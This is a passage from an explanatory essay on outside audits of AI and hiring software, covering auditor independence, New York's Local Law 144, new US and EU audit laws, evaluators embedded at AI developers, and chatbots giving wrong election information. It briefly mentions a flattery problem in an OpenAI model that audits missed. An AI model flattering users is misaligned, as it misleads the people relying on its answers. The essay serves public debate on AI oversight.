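The Gujarat trial is the best evidence that auditors report more honestly when the audited company doesn't choose or pay them, and other industries show a similar pattern. According to Raji and colleagues, car owners who can choose their inspector favour lenient ones. Emissions-testing stations that could sell a customer other services were more likely to pass cars that exceeded the limits. Kalkar and colleagues add the example of credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating.

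In many respectable audits, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Raji and colleagues found this arrangement in six of the ten third-party audit schemes they compared in the United States. Organic farms, for example, pay their certifiers, but a federal standard defines what counts as organic, and certifiers need accreditation, which they can lose. An AI company that hired an auditor in 2022 could usually decide what the standard was and who was qualified to apply it.

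### HireVue and Pymetrics

HireVue, which sells software that assesses job applicants in recorded interviews, hired the consulting firm ORCAA to conduct an outside audit. According to Raji and colleagues, the audit covered the documentation for just one of HireVue's assessments and included no independent evaluation of the company's data or models. HireVue announced the results through its own public relations channels and required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the report.

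Pymetrics, which screens applicants with computer games, worked with computer scientists from Northeastern University. The scientists called their method a "cooperative audit" and let Pymetrics help decide which questions to ask. Their contract also restricted what they could share. However, they examined the company's source code, so they had more access than HireVue's auditors did. They mainly tested whether the software selected people of different sexes and ethnic groups at similar rates, as the company had promised. They did not set out to test whether people who do well at the games also do well at the job.

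Neither case proves the software was unfair. But an applicant who reads that an outside firm has audited a hiring tool might reasonably assume that the auditors tested it on applicants like her or checked whether it picks good employees.

A company can also use a favourable result to distract from what the audit didn't cover. Clearview AI, which sells face-recognition software, advertised that its product was "100% accurate" across demographic groups, according to a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues point out that this claim didn't address the lawsuits over how Clearview had collected images of people's faces.

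### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City has required outside audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that relies heavily on an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias within the year before using it. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor can't have helped develop or use the tool and can't have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor, but either may choose and pay the auditor.

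Local Law 144 requires auditors to divide the selection rate of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 400 of 1,000 men (40%) and 280 of 1,000 women (28%), the ratio for women is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The law also doesn't require any test by age or disability.

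Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society checked 391 employers in a study published in 2024. Only 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Some of the others may not have used such a tool, and some may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs because their managers had enough say in hiring. An outsider can't tell these employers from those that ignored the law.

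In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The city department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about hiring tools in those two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls about hiring tools were not routed correctly.

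Even if the helpline had worked, few people would have had reason to call, because candidates who don't receive the legally required notice don't know that software scored them. The Comptroller's staff found far more by checking what employers had published instead of relying on complaints. New York's experience also suggests that when the law requires companies to hire an outside auditor, another outsider needs to check that they comply.

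### Data, time and permission to publish

Outsiders often lack data even when they have legal authority to ask for it. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's state auditors tried to examine an algorithm that the state's unemployment agency used. The agency depended on a contractor for the data and did not give the auditors credible, complete and timely answers. Facebook once agreed to share data with social scientists, but the data arrived late, with parts missing and no explanation of what the entries meant.

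Secrecy is a weak excuse for denying outside auditors access, because every established audit scheme that Raji and colleagues examined gives auditors some access to confidential information. Access can also be indirect. When NIST, the US standards institute, tests face-recognition software, companies let it run their models through an interface without handing them over.

Auditors also have little time. The audit of AstraZeneca took 14 weeks, while leading AI developers release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A chatbot audit that took as long could be out of date before it was finished. A quicker audit avoids this but gives auditors less chance to pursue an unexpected result.

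Auditors who find a problem may not be free to publish it. Outsiders who investigate without the company's permission can face legal threats. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and Clearview subpoenaed civil society groups that had scrutinised it. Auditors with permission usually have a contract that limits what they can say. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets. The concern is legitimate, since a report could reveal how a company trains its models. But a company that can remove trade secrets from a report may also be able to remove embarrassing findings, and readers can't tell which were removed.

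### Testing the product that people use

An outsider may also test a different product from the one the public uses. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good put common voter questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools, using wording from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example by making them miss a deadline. Anthropic's Claude did worst, with one in three answers wrong or outdated. Microsoft's Copilot got one in four wrong and ChatGPT one in ten.

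McQue (2026) covered the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic's spokesman said that some of Claude's safeguards might not have been active because the testers had done part of their work through the API, the interface software developers use to send questions directly to a model. The testers replied that they had separately checked Claude's answers through the API against those on the website and found them comparable.

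Anthropic's objection is plausible. A company's own chatbot can have extra instructions, filters and tools, and a model that looks up a registration deadline will probably do better than one that relies on memory. But if the testers' comparison was sound, the difference had little effect here. Anthropic could help settle the question by asking the same questions with every safeguard switched on and publishing the answers.

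API results matter even when the chatbot answers differently, because other companies build products on the API. Proof News, which got different answers from the same model through the API and the chatbot, made this point after AI companies dismissed its earlier findings for relying on the API. A voter who asks a question on a local newspaper's website, for example, may get an answer from the API without knowing it.

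Outsiders also don't know how often people ask a given question. Anthropic told NPR that in one week in September, requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude. Only Anthropic has the records to calculate this. If there were 20 million US conversations a week, a hypothetical number, about 2,000 would be such requests. The 0.01% figure doesn't cover questions about deadlines and polling places, where the testers found the errors, so it is little help in estimating how many voters Claude misled.

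### What the law requires in late 2026

Several US states passed laws on outside AI audits in 2026. Most of these laws concern independent verification organisations, which Kalkar and colleagues define as licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. The table is based on their account.

| Law | What it does | Who has to have an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 (May) | Starts a pilot in which the state can select up to five organisations to assess AI systems against its own risk standards | Nobody; companies volunteer |
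| Illinois SB 315 (July) | Requires yearly third-party audits from 2028, covering catastrophic risks | Large developers of the most advanced models |
| California SB 813 (September) | Lets organisations earn an official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, with a 2028 deadline | Nobody |
| California AB 1405 (September) | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 | Nobody |

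Illinois is the only one of these states that requires developers to get an audit. Its auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but the law doesn't name an agency to designate them. Much will depend on how regulators and courts interpret financial independence. Even if it owns no shares in a developer, an audit firm that gets half its income from that developer has a stronger reason to keep it happy than a firm with 50 clients does.

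In Connecticut, a company that volunteers for an assessment and passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. This may persuade more companies to take part, but it could also help a company defend itself against someone harmed by a fault the assessment never examined, unless courts check what the assessment covered.

Two federal proposals would require the most advanced developers to undergo assessments twice a year. Both focus on catastrophic risk. One of them, a discussion draft from June 2026, would also override some state AI laws.

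The EU's AI Act lets developers assess most high-risk systems themselves. It lists eight areas in which AI can be high-risk. In seven of them, including hiring, education, credit, policing and migration, the developer checks its own documentation and quality controls against the Act and declares that the system complies. In the eighth, biometrics, which includes software that identifies people by their faces, the developer may choose self-assessment only if it has fully applied the official technical standards. Otherwise, an outside body must assess the system. AI built into products such as medical devices follows the rules for those products, which often require an outside assessor.

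EU lawmakers agreed during 2026 to postpone the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. So a company that sells the same hiring tool in New York and Paris may need an outside bias audit for New York and, from December 2027, its own signed declaration for Paris. The European assessment is much broader, since it also covers matters such as data quality, human oversight and record-keeping.

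Probably none of these laws would cover the photo booth. Company X is not a large developer of advanced models, and the booth's users are not applying for jobs. Under the preamble to the EU's Act, detecting a smile counts as recognising emotions only if the software uses the smile to infer what someone feels.

### Evaluators hosted by the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further than any law required and let independent evaluators work inside their companies, with access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this could help. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. According to Apollo Research, such tests could not have caught the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development.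 Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model by its own staff. An outsider with only the finished model can't check this. Apollo Research has an interest in embedded evaluation, since it has been working to become an embedded evaluator.

Anthropic first announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a team from METR, a non-profit that assesses advanced models, had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. The company was also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with Hugging Face. It said evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

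OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them. But he argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged on 12 September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a later and apparently weaker commitment, an accord between AI companies and the White House.

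Hosted evaluators could have most of the access that makes internal audits valuable, without depending on the company for their careers. But they may become more like insiders over time. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, cited by Raji and colleagues, found that auditors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. Replacing evaluators regularly would reduce this leniency, but each new team would need time to learn how the company's data and systems fit together. Many evaluators already have friends and former colleagues at the developers and similar ideas about which risks matter, according to research cited by Kalkar and colleagues.

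The company also chooses which evaluators to invite, and without a law or a binding contract it can stop inviting them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between taking part in an evaluation and controlling it. In a 2025 international test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing and analysis, and the published record does not show Kenya running any of the models. The paper also examines twelve African evaluation projects. Those that designed their own tests but lacked control over the computers, funding or model access behind them were at most partly independent. These projects had far fewer resources than METR, but an evaluator inside Anthropic or OpenAI depends on the company in the same way.

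### Frontier audits and everyday harms

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for deep outside audits of the most advanced AI developers. They argue that publishing more information can't replace such audits because some details should stay secret and only experts can understand others. Like a financial auditor, an outside auditor can read the secret material and tell the public whether the company's claims are accurate. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, including security and decisions about safety, and to choose their own measures instead of confirming results on tests the company selected.

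Their proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which they describe as the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw some conclusions about a particular system. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access and less trust in the company's statements. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but they concede that the top two levels are not yet feasible. Labeling audits this way would help readers. If HireVue's audit had been labeled with a low level, for example, an applicant would have known not to expect much from it.

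Kalkar and colleagues object that current plans for outside audits serve developers' needs and neglect everyone else's. The audits tend to test the model on its own, and the laws and bills concentrate on catastrophes. Kalkar and colleagues cite a draft bill from Anthropic that would have the government act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A hospital choosing a chatbot needs different evidence, such as whether the answers are right for its patients and whether nurses can spot the wrong ones. The same model might draft emails in one office and reject job applicants in another, and perhaps only the second use needs an outside audit.

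The criticism applies more to the Illinois law and the federal proposals than to the plan by Brundage and colleagues. Their four categories of risk are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, weak information security and wider social effects, and their examples include false medical information, addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm. An auditor following their plan might well have tested for the flattery that OpenAI missed. But they propose audits only for the most advanced developers, so the plan would not cover a small firm that sells biased hiring software.

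Giving priority to catastrophic risks seems reasonable where audits are scarce and a single failure could kill thousands of people. But it leaves most of the problems that internal audits miss unaddressed. Discrimination by a welfare model or a hiring tool usually comes to light through its effects on particular people in a particular setting, and auditors who test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons won't find it. Several people on each side of this debate work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, so both sides may benefit if governments adopt their ideas.

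### Arrangements that would help

Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay compulsory fees into a fund, whose administrator would choose and pay the auditor. The company could object to an auditor with a conflict of interest or the wrong expertise, but it couldn't pick a replacement. The auditor would earn the same fee whatever the result. This removes the auditor's main reason to please the company, but it requires a new public body that could be slow, underfunded or open to political pressure. Even an independent auditor may not think of the right test, as NIST's early face-recognition work showed.

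To secure access, they suggest that auditors list what they need before starting and that an arbitrator settle disputes. If the company still withholds something, the auditor should be able to report that the evidence was insufficient. Otherwise, an auditor who receives half the data may test only that half, find nothing wrong and issue a reassuring report.

Raji and colleagues recommend a public register with at least a summary of every audit. The audited company could keep its secrets out of the summary, but it couldn't hide the audit or be the only one to describe its results. US regulators use a compromise for financial audit firms, publishing defects that inspectors find in a firm's quality controls only if the firm doesn't fix them within 12 months. This gives firms a reason to act quickly, though their clients may not know about the defects for a year. Repeat audits also help. They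 revealed that Facebook's system was still discriminating in job and housing advertisements after the company had said it would stop.

A national system for reporting incidents could direct auditors to products that people complain about. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which complaints about nursing homes predicted the results of their next inspections. But residents of poorer and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report some kinds of problem, so a regulator that simply counts complaints might send auditors to the wrong places.

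Finally, outside researchers can look for flaws without waiting to be commissioned. In software security, the established practice is for researchers to tell the company privately, give it time to fix the flaw and then publish. A researcher who found that a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Spanish could do the same. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted practices, so that companies can't sue them for reporting flaws. Companies would also need someone to handle these reports, because many security teams expect reports of stolen passwords and may not know what to do with one about unfair treatment.

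| Gap | Arrangement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The company picks a lenient auditor | A regulator or independent fund assigns and pays the auditor | Few people are qualified, and they may share the industry's blind spots |
| The auditor sees only what the company selects | Guaranteed access, with "insufficient evidence" as a possible result | Some data doesn't exist, and the auditor has to know what to ask for |
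| The company hides or rewrites the findings | A public register of audits, with summaries | Readers can't check the confidential parts, and publication alone doesn't oblige the company to fix anything |
| Harm appears only after release | Incident reports from users, workers and the public | People who don't know that AI affected them can't report it |
| Nobody on the audit team thinks of the problem | Flaw disclosure, with legal protection for outside researchers | Researchers can test only systems they can reach, and the company may ignore them |
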